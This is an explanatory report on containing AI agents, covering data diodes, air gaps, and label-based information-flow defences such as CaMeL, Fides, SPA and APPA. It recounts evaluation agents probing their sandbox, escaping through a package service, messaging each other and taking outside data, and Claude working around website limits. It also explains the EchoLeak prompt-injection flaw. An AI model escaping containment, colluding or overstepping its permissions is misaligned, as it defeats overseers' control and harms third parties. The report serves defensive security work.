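Several security companies argued that OpenAI should have used stronger isolation. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying, "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump." Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl agreed that developers should consider an air gap. Chris Konrad of World Wide Technology recommended a safe place for testing and said his company offers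 one to customers.

Dutta makes a more specific proposal in *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, written for the diode maker OPSWAT. The agents would work in an isolated environment with its own package collection and no path to the internet. Approved software would enter through a one-way link. Dutta claims that this would have blocked the attack at every stage.

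The claim is right about the escape itself. A flaw in the package service could not have opened a path to the internet if none had existed. Diode hardware has no return path for software to open, so its protection would not have depended on Artifactory being free of flaws. An air gap or an inward diode would almost certainly have kept these agents away from Hugging Face, provided that OpenAI had closed every other connection.

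Closing the others is difficult because the sandbox carries out actions chosen by a model that runs on other machines. Actions and results have to pass between the sandbox and those machines throughout a test. The isolated area would therefore need to include the containers, the model's servers, the scoring program and any other service the test uses. Defence agencies already run commercial models inside isolated networks, so this is possible, but OpenAI would have to set aside a lot of expensive computing equipment for it.

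Researchers also want to get results out. If they receive only a pass or a fail for each of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, the results contain at most 898 bits, or about 112 bytes. But they usually want complete records of what the agents did, which are far larger and contain text the agents wrote. A second diode could carry these records out, but it would give the system an outward path, and the data would need the same checks as any other release. Staff should at least avoid opening an agent's files on a computer with broad internet access.

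Dutta's claim about every stage goes too far. Agents inside an isolated area could still have exchanged messages through a shared package service and attacked any OpenAI systems there. Preventing that requires boundaries between runs. Dutta also proposes keeping sensitive data and test answers behind a diode, but the agents took material from Hugging Face, which exchanges files with the public. OpenAI could isolate its own agents, but a diode on its own network could not protect Hugging Face's data from other intruders.

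#### Importing packages in advance

An isolated test still needs software. OpenAI could choose the packages beforehand, download and check them outside the isolated area, and then load them in as a fixed collection. If an agent requested a missing package, the request would not cause a connection to the outside, as it can with a live service, and the package would stay unavailable until staff imported it. The collection should also be read-only, because agents could again use a writable one to communicate with each other. For example, staff could attach it to each virtual machine as a read-only disk, which would remove the need for a shared network service.

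This suits an evaluation like ExploitGym quite well, because its tasks are fixed and staff can work out most of what those tasks need. It suits open-ended programming less well. If an average task needs 20 packages and the collection has a 99% chance of including each one, the chance that all 20 are present is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five would lack something. Raising the probability to 99.9% would reduce this to about one in fifty, but would require a much more complete collection.

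Agents at OpenAI had tried to get around the sandbox before July. The earliest attempts the company describes came from agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach. It later found that agents probed their surroundings most when the tools or access they expected were missing or broken. Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Stricter isolation without better preparation could therefore leave more agents stuck and lead them to probe the remaining connections more. Before a run, staff should check that each task can be done with the material provided, and agents should have an acceptable way to report that it can't.

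Importing packages in advance still carries the supply-chain risk seen with Stuxnet's contractors, but it gives staff time to inspect each package, which a live service usually doesn't allow.

All the companies recommending stronger isolation had something to sell. OPSWAT makes diodes, Todyl and Accenture sell security products or advice, and World Wide Technology provides testing facilities. The article by Dutta, a product marketing manager, is marketing and reports no trial of the proposed design. Even so, OpenAI's response supports part of the argument, since the company initially cut off all outbound access and removed the package service. Its longer-term design still relies mainly on virtual machines, gateways and firewalls. OpenAI can reconfigure these to allow exceptions for particular research, which means it can also misconfigure them.

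### Live websites and a hardened test network

Anthropic tightened its own testing after the incident. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that its models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but it found no case in which an evaluation run inside its sandbox tooling had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic also introduced a program that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The program automatically blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

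In October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use. An agent with permission to browse can cause harm without escaping its sandbox. Tests that need a website can often use a copy, so that submitted forms reach nobody. The copy won't behave exactly like the live site, so the developer learns less about how the agent would act in ordinary use.

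In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published evidence that newer models are much better at breaking into networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

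| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. If the runs were independent, its true success rate could be as low as about 78% at the usual 95% confidence level, which is still far too high for anyone relying on a similar network to contain the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July breach, failed every time, so a boundary that holds against one generation of models may not hold against the next.

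The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. The models also had instructions to break in, so the results measure what they can do, not how often they would try it during ordinary work. Like OpenAI's sandbox, Zero Energy was a connected network protected largely by software, so the test provides no direct evidence about air gaps or diodes. It does weaken the case for relying on firewalls and access rules alone when an agent this capable is inside the network.

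## Microsoft 365 Copilot and information-flow control inside agents

OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in a software service to reach the internet, but an office assistant may be able to leak data using only its normal permissions. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed and fixed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work. Information-flow control, which tracks labels on the data an agent handles, is designed to prevent such leaks. In tests it has stopped nearly all attacks, but has often blocked legitimate work too.

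### The flaw in Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw that allowed text from outside an organisation to make Copilot disclose the organisation's internal data. The official record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-32711 and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025). Microsoft fixed it before the public disclosure in June and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it (Dissent, *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts*, 2025). Customers did not have to take any action (The Hacker News, *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*).

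A network boundary did not help because Copilot was allowed both to read the data and to produce content that reached the outside. A firewall controls which systems may connect, and the organisation wanted every connection involved here. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents among the material Copilot can read by design, which it needs to answer employees' questions.

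Copilot's permission checks did not help either. They determine whether an employee may read a file, but not whether a stranger's email should influence what happens to it. Willison argues that the danger arises whenever one system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An organisation can remove one of the three, but an assistant is much less useful if it can't read incoming mail, can't open internal files or can't send data out.

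### A check before every action

An agent's model writes a request to use a tool, and an ordinary program around the model carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) place a check in that program. Before each tool call, the check compares the call's labels with the tool's policy and refuses the call if they don't match.

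Information-flow control is the software counterpart of a guard, but it runs inside the agent's loop and checks where content came from instead of what it contains. It can therefore stop a harmless-looking sentence that the agent derived from a secret file, even if the sentence would pass any format check. It can also stop an email between two employees that never leaves the company's network.

A sandbox can't make such distinctions, so one that permits email also permits emails that carry sensitive data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore recommends label checks to complement sandboxes.

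### How labels combine

Each piece of data has two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity, following the Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules. When an agent combines data from two sources, the result takes the more secret of the two confidentiality labels and the less trusted of the two integrity labels. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give a general formula, which for ordered levels becomes

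(c₁, i₁) combined with (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂)).

The agent's context, meaning everything the model has in front of it, also has a label, which is the combination of the labels of everything it has read. Suppose a clerk at the supply office asks an agent to order food for a ship. The agent has three tools, each with its own policy:

- Emailing a supplier requires a context that is public and trusted.
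- Changing the stock ledger, which is on the Secret network, requires a trusted context.
- Saving a draft for the clerk to review, also on the Secret network, has no requirements.

| What the agent reads | Its context afterwards | Email supplier | Change ledger | Save draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk's request (public, trusted) | Public, trusted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The sailing schedule (secret, trusted) | Secret, trusted | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
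| A supplier's email (public, untrusted) | Secret, untrusted | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

After the last step, the check blocks the outgoing email for two reasons. The context contains a secret that the supplier may not read, and it contains text from a stranger that may have influenced the decision to send an email at all. If the agent had read the incoming email before the schedule, it would have ended with the same label.

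Each rule is also useful without the other. Costa and colleagues point out that the confidentiality rule limits the damage from prompt injection, though it does not prevent it, because a manipulated agent can send people only what they may already read. The rule would also stop an agent that has not been manipulated from revealing the sailing date by mistake. The integrity rule stops strangers from triggering important actions, but it would not prevent that mistake.

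Confidentiality labels can also be lists of permitted readers instead of levels. The combined list then contains only the people who appear on both:

readers(result) = readers(A) ∩ readers(B).

If Ana and Ben may read the schedule, and Ben and Carl may read the crew list, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben.

The drawback, as the table shows, is that one read can disable most of an agent's tools. The agent read the schedule to work out quantities and the email to find prices, and now it can't place the order. It also can't change the ledger, even for an unrelated task, because these rules never make a context less secret or more trusted. The office could start a new session, but the agent would then lose what it had learned.

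### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. It builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023 and uses two models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads emails and other untrusted material but has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and records the sources and permitted readers of every value.

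Suppose the clerk asks an agent to find a supplier's new address in its latest email and send it this week's order. The system goes through these steps:

1. The privileged model writes the plan without seeing the email.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and marks it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address, and the interpreter marks the address as coming from the email.
4. Before sending the order, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing mail.

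Text in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never receives it. The text can still supply a false address, and separating the two models would not prevent the agent from sending the order there. The policy check can block the order, for example by rejecting any address not in the office's own register.

CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text cannot rewrite the plan and that every tool call satisfies its policy, provided that the user's request, the system's own instructions and certain tools are trustworthy and the interpreter works correctly. Girrens and Wang say that CaMeL's protection also depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool, since no single rule covers them all. Such policies can express more than a comparison of labels can, but writing more of them creates more chances for error. Using Python also makes the interpreter harder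 to secure, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, which recommends a purpose-built language.

CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. If every order needs an officer's approval and the plan omits that step, the agent may work for an hour before the interpreter refuses to send the order. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check that examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the system shows it to the planner, which tries to correct the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

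### Fides: hiding data from the model

Microsoft's Fides, which Costa and colleagues built, lets the model choose each step as it goes, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns data that would make the context more secret or less trusted, Fides stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool. For example, it can forward three emails to the clerk without seeing their text, so the context stays trusted.

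Some tasks require the model to know what the data contains. If the clerk asks the agent to book a delivery slot whenever a supplier requests one, the agent has to find out whether an email contains a request. Fides can ask a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no. A hostile email might cause a wrong answer, but a one-bit answer is too small to carry a new instruction, so the office's policy may let the agent act on the answer. The delivery details go directly from the quarantined model into another variable, and from there to the booking tool.

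Fides guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data does not flow directly to places where its label forbids it. The guarantee does not cover what an observer may infer from timing or from which tools the agent uses and in what order. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would in effect forbid most outgoing actions once the agent had read anything secret. They assume that the user, the system's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

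By default, Fides checks tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. The Copilot flaw is a reason to be cautious about this default, because content an assistant produces may itself reach outsiders. Costa and colleagues say a deployment can check replies too.

### SPA: checking the whole plan

SPA, from the University of South Florida, also plans before it reads. The planner writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step, and a checker works out the labels of every value before any tool runs. If any step would break a rule, SPA rejects the whole plan. Girrens and Wang allow no second attempt, so that a planner cannot keep adjusting an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it.

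SPA also covers some inferences that Fides does not. For example, a plan might order extra bread only if a ship sails this week. The order contains nothing secret, but its existence depends on the secret sailing schedule. SPA gives every step inside a condition the label of the data the condition tests, so it treats the order as secret and blocks it.

The system was designed for agents that remember earlier work. For example, a user might ask an agent on Monday to save an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. A false account number in the invoice would do no harm until the payment. SPA stores the invoice with its original labels and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of it. The account number is still labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so a payment tool that requires trusted data will reject it.

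These guarantees depend on the organisation setting the labels and tool policies correctly. They also do not cover leaks through channels below the plan level, such as the behaviour of the machine.

### APPA: what to do after a refusal

Refusing an action keeps data safe but leaves the user's task unfinished. APPA, which Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) describe in *APPA*, responds to a refusal by looking for a permitted way to continue. It has four main remedies:

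- The agent can complete a missing earlier step, such as a required review.
- An authorised person or program can approve that exact call, once.
- An approved tool can transform the data, for instance by removing names.
- The agent can do the reading in a separate branch, which the system then discards.

With the last remedy, the supply office's agent could create a branch to read a supplier's email, which would make the branch's context untrusted but not the main agent's. Before the branch starts, the system fixes the form of its answer, such as a whole number for the price and one of four delivery dates, and does not allow free text. A manipulated branch could still return a false price, so the office has to decide whether the main agent may treat the answer as trusted. Discarding the branch does not undo any effects it has already had outside the branch.

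APPA also computes the label a call would produce before allowing it. This matters when a single call reads a confidential ledger and emails it. The agent's label would not yet reflect any secret data before the call, so checking only that label would allow the email.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that APPA makes a call that breaks a release rule only if someone with the right authority has approved that exact call, and that the approval doesn't extend to later calls. The proof assumes that the descriptions of what each tool does are accurate and that the code for checking and transforming data is correct. It does not cover covert channels that a malicious model might use.

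### Test results

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, where some of the data contains planted instructions. Kravchenko and colleagues instead used an existing benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and one they built, Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer corporate tasks.

| System and benchmark | Tasks completed | Baseline | Successful attacks |
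|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Comparable to baseline | Other agents without this protection | Almost none |
| Fides, AgentDojo | 50% | 84% for an ordinary agent without checks | None |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 29% | 53% for SPA without flow control | None |
| APPA, Bench-Corp | 88–90% | 90–92.5% for unguarded versions | None |

The CaMeL result is taken from the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). The Fides percentages are simple averages across the four environments. The rows should not be read as a ranking because the tests used different models and policies, and APPA was also tested on different tasks.

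In the Fides evaluation, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks. Hiding data in variables reduced this to about 61%, and enforcing the policies reduced it further to 50%. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore came from the model's trouble working with hidden data. That loss should shrink as models improve. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, hiding data lowered the completion rate by only about six percentage points.

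The rest of the loss is harder to remove because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids when the file is untrusted. An ordinary agent under the same policies, without any hiding, completed only 42% of all tasks, so Fides recovers some of the usefulness lost to simple label checks.

SPA's results are less encouraging. Flow control reduced its completion rate by 24 percentage points, and the checker rejected about 53% of plans, mostly because they used untrusted data in actions that required trusted data. Flow control stopped four of 949 attacks. The other 945 had already failed against SPA without flow control, at least partly because the text containing the attacks never reaches its planner. When Girrens and Wang split the tasks into several requests to test the system's memory, flow control again reduced SPA's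 completion rate, this time by about 27 points.

AgentDojo no longer tests the label checks very hard, so this does not mean that they are useless. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out because leading models resist its planted instructions without any protection. Girrens and Wang also say that it barely tests the delayed attacks that SPA was built to stop. A score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo was therefore stronger evidence in 2025 than it is now, because an ordinary agent in the Fides tests then fell for 152 of them. Even then, Costa and colleagues had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a real organisation doesn't know in advance where an attack will appear.

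On Bench-Corp, 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded against unguarded agents, while none of 600 succeeded against APPA. On AgentThreatBench, APPA completed 64–77% of tasks, and none of 720 attacks succeeded. When the researchers told unguarded agents to follow instructions found in their material, 40–69% of attacks succeeded.

Most of APPA's usefulness comes from the remedies. Without its suggestions for how to continue, one model's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell from 88% to 35%, and without the separate branches it fell to 56.5%. Neither version let an attack through. However, the developers designed Bench-Corp to test this kind of recovery, and the episodes repeat a few dozen task designs, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary office. APPA also did much better than two versions of Fides in these tests, but Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the Fides policies themselves and left out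 several rules that Bench-Corp requires, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-configured Fides would perform.

### Following labels through a model

Ordinary software can record which values came from a secret file, but a language model mixes everything in its context to produce each word. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. A summary of 20 files is then labeled secret if any one of them is, even if the summary uses nothing from that file. Eventually almost everything has the most restrictive label, and the labels no longer distinguish sensitive data from the rest.

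A more precise method would have to establish which inputs influenced an output. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) note in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that a defence cannot observe this directly and must infer it from the workings of a neural network. Researchers could remove one input at a time and see whether the agent's action changes, or study the model's internal calculations. But a system that lowers a label because an input probably had no influence gives up some of the certainty that makes labels attractive.

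Dividing the work among several agents also helps. The supply office could let one agent read the sailing schedule and another read suppliers' emails, so that neither has both in its context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of tasks and measured the share of tool calls made in a sensitive context. This share fell when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when a few agents handled all the sensitive tools.

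More connections also mean more to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Sensitive labels kept spreading even with the best possible arrangement. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't solve the problem and that organisations also need safe ways to lower labels. Their simulation ran no language models and never allowed a label to be lowered, so it is better evidence of this general pattern than of how much work a real office would lose.

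### Policies that lose their meaning

A label check enforces the policy it is given, which may differ from what someone intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that existing systems usually rely on a language model to translate instructions such as "don't share sensitive data" into formal rules, and that nobody can yet verify the translation.

A correct policy can also lose its restrictions on the way to the tool that carries it out. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the agent's credential for the mail service says only that it may send mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly and would deliver anything to anyone. To avoid this, every effect that the system allows must also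 be one that the approved policy allows:

effects the system allows ⊆ effects the policy allows.

The system must not allow anything the policy forbids, though it may block some actions the policy allows, which can prevent useful work. Checking this requires an accurate description of what each tool can do. If a tool starts forwarding data to an outside service, the old description is wrong even though the tool's name and inputs are the same. This is another case of transitive access, and a label check cannot detect it unless someone updates the description.

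Zhou and Zhang also warn against granting permissions for a plan without checking whether the task requires that plan. An agent might analyse records on the office's own computers or send them to an outside service. If it proposes only the outside service, the office may grant exactly the permissions required for that plan and still disclose data unnecessarily.

### Deciding what to release

Under strict label rules, an agent that has read the sailing schedule can never tell a supplier when to deliver. The office therefore has to make exceptions. Declassification does this for secret data, and endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a particular purpose.

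Limiting an exception to a short answer makes it safer, but someone must still authorise it. Zhou and Zhang consider a workflow in which a yes-or-no answer determines whether a draft may go outside the organisation. A wrong yes releases the whole document, so the person or program that answers must have the authority to do so. Similarly, a digital signature can establish who wrote a document but not whether its advice is safe to follow.

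Many systems leave these decisions to a person. Costa and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests get tired and approve them without much thought. APPA's single-use approvals limit the harm from one bad decision but may increase the number of requests. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting one approval cover a group of related actions within clear limits. This seems sensible for routine food orders, because an officer could approve a supplier, port and maximum quantity once a week instead of approving every message.

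### Assurance compared with a hardware boundary

A data diode blocks backward traffic even if someone mislabels a file, writes a bad policy or takes control of the computers at both ends. Information-flow control's guarantee holds only if the labels and policies are correct, the checking program and the operating system beneath it work as intended, and every outgoing action passes through the check.

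The checking program must also withstand attacks by the agent, so *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends making it small and specific to this purpose. An interpreter that handles only a few kinds of step gives agents less to attack than the general-purpose package service that OpenAI's agents broke through. But it may still have flaws, and current models are very good at finding flaws in software.

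This difference remains despite the mathematical proofs behind Fides and APPA, which show that the designs are sound if their assumptions hold but do not rule out a mistake in the code or a wrong label on a document. The teams that built Fides, SPA and APPA also ran the tests described here, whereas a government laboratory has evaluated at least one commercial diode.

Labels can, however, make distinctions that hardware can't. An inward diode around a company's files would have stopped Copilot from disclosing them, but it would still have let the outsider's text in, and it would have stopped employees from answering email through the same network. A label check can block a message that contains the sailing schedule and allow one that orders potatoes.

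Diodes and labels also fail differently. To get data past a diode, someone has to find another route, which staff can look for by tracing cables and searching for drives. When a label is wrong, the system approves the data's release by the normal route and logs an ordinary message.

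## Which pattern suits which agent deployment

The right boundary for an agent depends mainly on which way data has to move and what harm that movement could do. An agent that monitors a power plant needs a steady supply of readings but doesn't have to send anything back to the machinery, while one that answers the public has to send data out with every reply. Four hypothetical deployments show how these needs affect the choice.

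Official advice would rule out some of these deployments for now. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals the same advice in August. This is a sensible default for anyone new to agents, but some of these governments already run AI models on classified networks. Organisations that use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks can still follow most of the specific recommendations.

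### An agent that advises a power plant

Suppose a power plant wants an agent to spot failing pumps and generators early. The agent needs sensor readings and maintenance records, and the engineers need its advice, but the agent has no need to operate anything. An outward diode fits this job well:

plant → diode → copy of the data → agent → engineers

The agent works outside the control network, and the engineers make any changes themselves.

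The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners recommend much the same arrangement in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise plants to push data out to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the control network. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer but don't insist on diode hardware.

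According to CISA and its partners, small predictive models typically work close to the machinery, while language models typically work in the business network on exported data. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, because the models can be unreliable and invent information.

The diode stops a manipulated or mistaken agent from sending commands to the plant, however capable the agent is. But some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to work, and installing one inside the control network could open a path around the diode. The agencies advise plants to ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant connection, and to get the right to turn off its AI features.

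An agent's bad advice can still affect the machinery if engineers act on it. Engineers who always do what the agent recommends have in effect given it control. The agencies suggest handling recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. They also want staff to know how to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or what a person can see and hear. These checks would also help if an attack had falsified the plant's own readings, as Stuxnet did.

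False alarms make careful checking harder. Suppose the agent checks 200 machines a day and one develops a real fault every five days. If the agent catches every fault but wrongly flags 1% of healthy machines, it produces about two false alarms a day, or ten for each real fault. Engineers who find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven may stop looking closely. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about one false alarm per real fault. An agent that is right about 99% of healthy machines may still be too unreliable for this job.

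The exported readings also need protection. CISA and its partners warn that measurements can reveal what a plant is doing, and that collecting them in one place could help an attacker plan more precise damage. Leaked network diagrams and control logic are more dangerous because they stay useful to an attacker for years. The plant should export only the readings and records the agent needs.

Apart from the price of the diode, the main drawback is that the agent can't act quickly. This hardly matters for maintenance. In a fictional example from the agencies, an AI system has to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, so an engineer has time to spend a day checking a warning. Tasks that need a response within seconds should stay with conventional automation, whose behaviour engineers can test much more thoroughly.

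### An analyst's agent that reads public material

An inward diode suits an intelligence analyst who has Secret reports about a shipping company and wants an agent to compare them with news articles, company records and social media. The model runs inside the classified network, which has to receive public material but doesn't have to send anything out automatically.

The diode keeps the agent from sending secret files out through the import link. It also hides what the analyst is looking for. A live web search sends an outside company a query that may itself be sensitive. For example, searching for the same obscure seaport every morning reveals an interest in it. With a one-way feed, staff on the low side can collect news about 5,000 ports every day, and the agent can search the copy inside. An outsider who watches the collection learns little about which port matters.

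Capacity is unlikely to be a problem for text. At 5 kilobytes each, 200,000 articles make one gigabyte, which a 10-megabit link can carry in about 13 minutes. Video and satellite images need far more capacity. Deciding in advance what to collect is harder, because the agent can't follow a link to a page that nobody imported.

The analyst therefore needs a way to ask for missing sources. A guard could pass requests chosen from a fixed list of topics, though each choice would send a few bits of information out. The analyst could instead use a system that opens separate workspaces from one device on the most trusted network, which the Australian Signals Directorate lists among the common uses of cross-domain solutions. They could then browse the live web in one window while the agent worked in another. This is more flexible, but the searches would again reveal what the analyst wants to know.

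Harmful text can still reach the agent. A planted article might lead it to describe a suspicious company as harmless, giving the analyst a false report even though no data had leaked. Dividing the work between two agents would not prevent this, because one could pass the false claim to the other in a summary. Analysts should be able to see the source of each important claim and check it.

A planted instruction could also make the agent add secret details to a report meant for an ally, so a person should review every report before it goes out.

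Under this arrangement, an agent has older information and often runs on an older model. In February 2026 the best version of Claude Gov was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's risk report, while commercial customers already had the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. All Claude Gov users had at least a Secret clearance and worked on accredited networks. Those requirements reduce the risk of deliberate misuse but don't protect against an instruction hidden in an imported web page.

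### An agent that answers outsiders from confidential records

A hospital agent that answers patients' questions about appointments and test results has to receive questions from outside, and every useful answer it sends contains something confidential. The hospital can use a guard that passes short replies in fixed formats, and have a person release anything else. A single diode would block either the questions or the answers, and an air gap would make most replies too slow.

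The agent might choose among eight standard replies, such as "your result is ready" or "please phone the clinic". If a reply includes an appointment time, the guard can copy it from the booking system so the agent never writes it. The agent then controls only three bits of each reply's content. A manipulated agent could choose the wrong reply, but it couldn't describe a diagnosis.

Even a correctly formatted reply can go to the wrong person. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it, and that sending needs its own conditions on the content, the recipient and any approval. The hospital should use an ordinary program to check who is asking and give the agent only that patient's record. An instruction hidden in the question then can't make the agent reveal another patient's data, because the agent doesn't have it.

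Broad access would make the same mistake much more serious. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives an agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent relies on, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone with few permissions can misuse the agent's broader ones.

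Permissions can also become out of date, for example if a patient changes phone numbers after a nurse approves a message but before the system sends it. Zhou and Zhang note that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval may make a waiting message invalid, so the hospital should check both again just before delivery. The system also needs a way to avoid sending the same message twice if the phone company's confirmation gets lost.

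Some information remains exposed whatever the format. A text from a cancer clinic suggests a diagnosis even if it contains only a time, and any reply may confirm that somebody is a patient. Sending texts from one number for the whole hospital would help with the first problem. Limiting how many questions a person can ask would make it harder to piece together a record from many harmless-looking answers.

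The Australian Signals Directorate says that running a full cross-domain solution securely is likely to cost much more than running other systems of similar scale. A hospital probably doesn't need one to send appointment times. A small program that accepts only the eight reply codes would give the hospital much of the benefit, though with less assurance that nobody can get around the program.

### Human release when there is too much to review

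Some patients will ask questions that no standard reply covers, and a person then has to review the agent's free-text answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as sending data out of a network. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. Otherwise, an agent could avoid review by treating a sensitive reply as routine.

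Human release works only if the reviewer pays attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before each risky action. Anthropic reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless. Software developers checking their own tools also differ from staff trained to release medical information. But the drop in attention is a serious concern for any office that plans to send one reviewer hundreds of messages a day.

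Suppose the hospital sends 400 replies a day and each takes three minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day, which is the work of nearly three full-time staff. If standard replies cover 360 of them, reviewing the other 40 would take two hours.

The effect on leaks could be larger still. Suppose one free-text reply in 100 contains something it shouldn't, and tired reviewers catch half of these. At 400 replies a day, about two bad ones get through daily. At 40 a day, one would get through every five days. If the lighter load also helped reviewers catch 90%, one would get through every 25 days. The catch rates are invented, but the example illustrates why the hospital should reduce the number of reviews before trying to improve reviewers' accuracy.

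A technical boundary can reduce the number of permission requests a developer has to review. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that restricted what it could change and reach, and reported that this cut permission requests by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026). The sandbox limits harmful actions and leaves the developer more time to consider the remaining requests.

Stricter approval makes sense for rare releases of valuable data. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the permission expires automatically. This process would be too slow for 40 patient messages a day, but it would suit an agent's request to export a whole database.

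The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and adding a person when the stakes are high. This would save staff time, but copies of the same model may overlook the same problem. The hospital could occasionally add a test reply with a known mistake to measure how well its reviewers, whether people or agents, are doing. It should also plan for when reviewers fall behind. Waiting replies should stay in the queue, and urgent questions should go to a nurse by phone.

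### A coding agent that needs packages

A software company may want an agent to edit its private source code and run tests. The agent needs outside software packages, and its finished code has to reach the company's main repository. The company can import approved packages in advance and run the agent in a virtual machine with no internet connection. Keeping those packages in a read-only collection also closes the kind of indirect route that OpenAI's agents found through a live package service.

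Limiting agents to a fixed collection of packages fits the official guidance quite closely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking that outside components come from trusted sources and limiting agents to an approved list of tools and versions. They warn that tools which load new packages while running expose an organisation to more untrusted code. Attackers also publish harmful tools under names similar to those of well-known ones. With a fixed collection, an agent that gets a name slightly wrong receives an error instead of the attacker's package.

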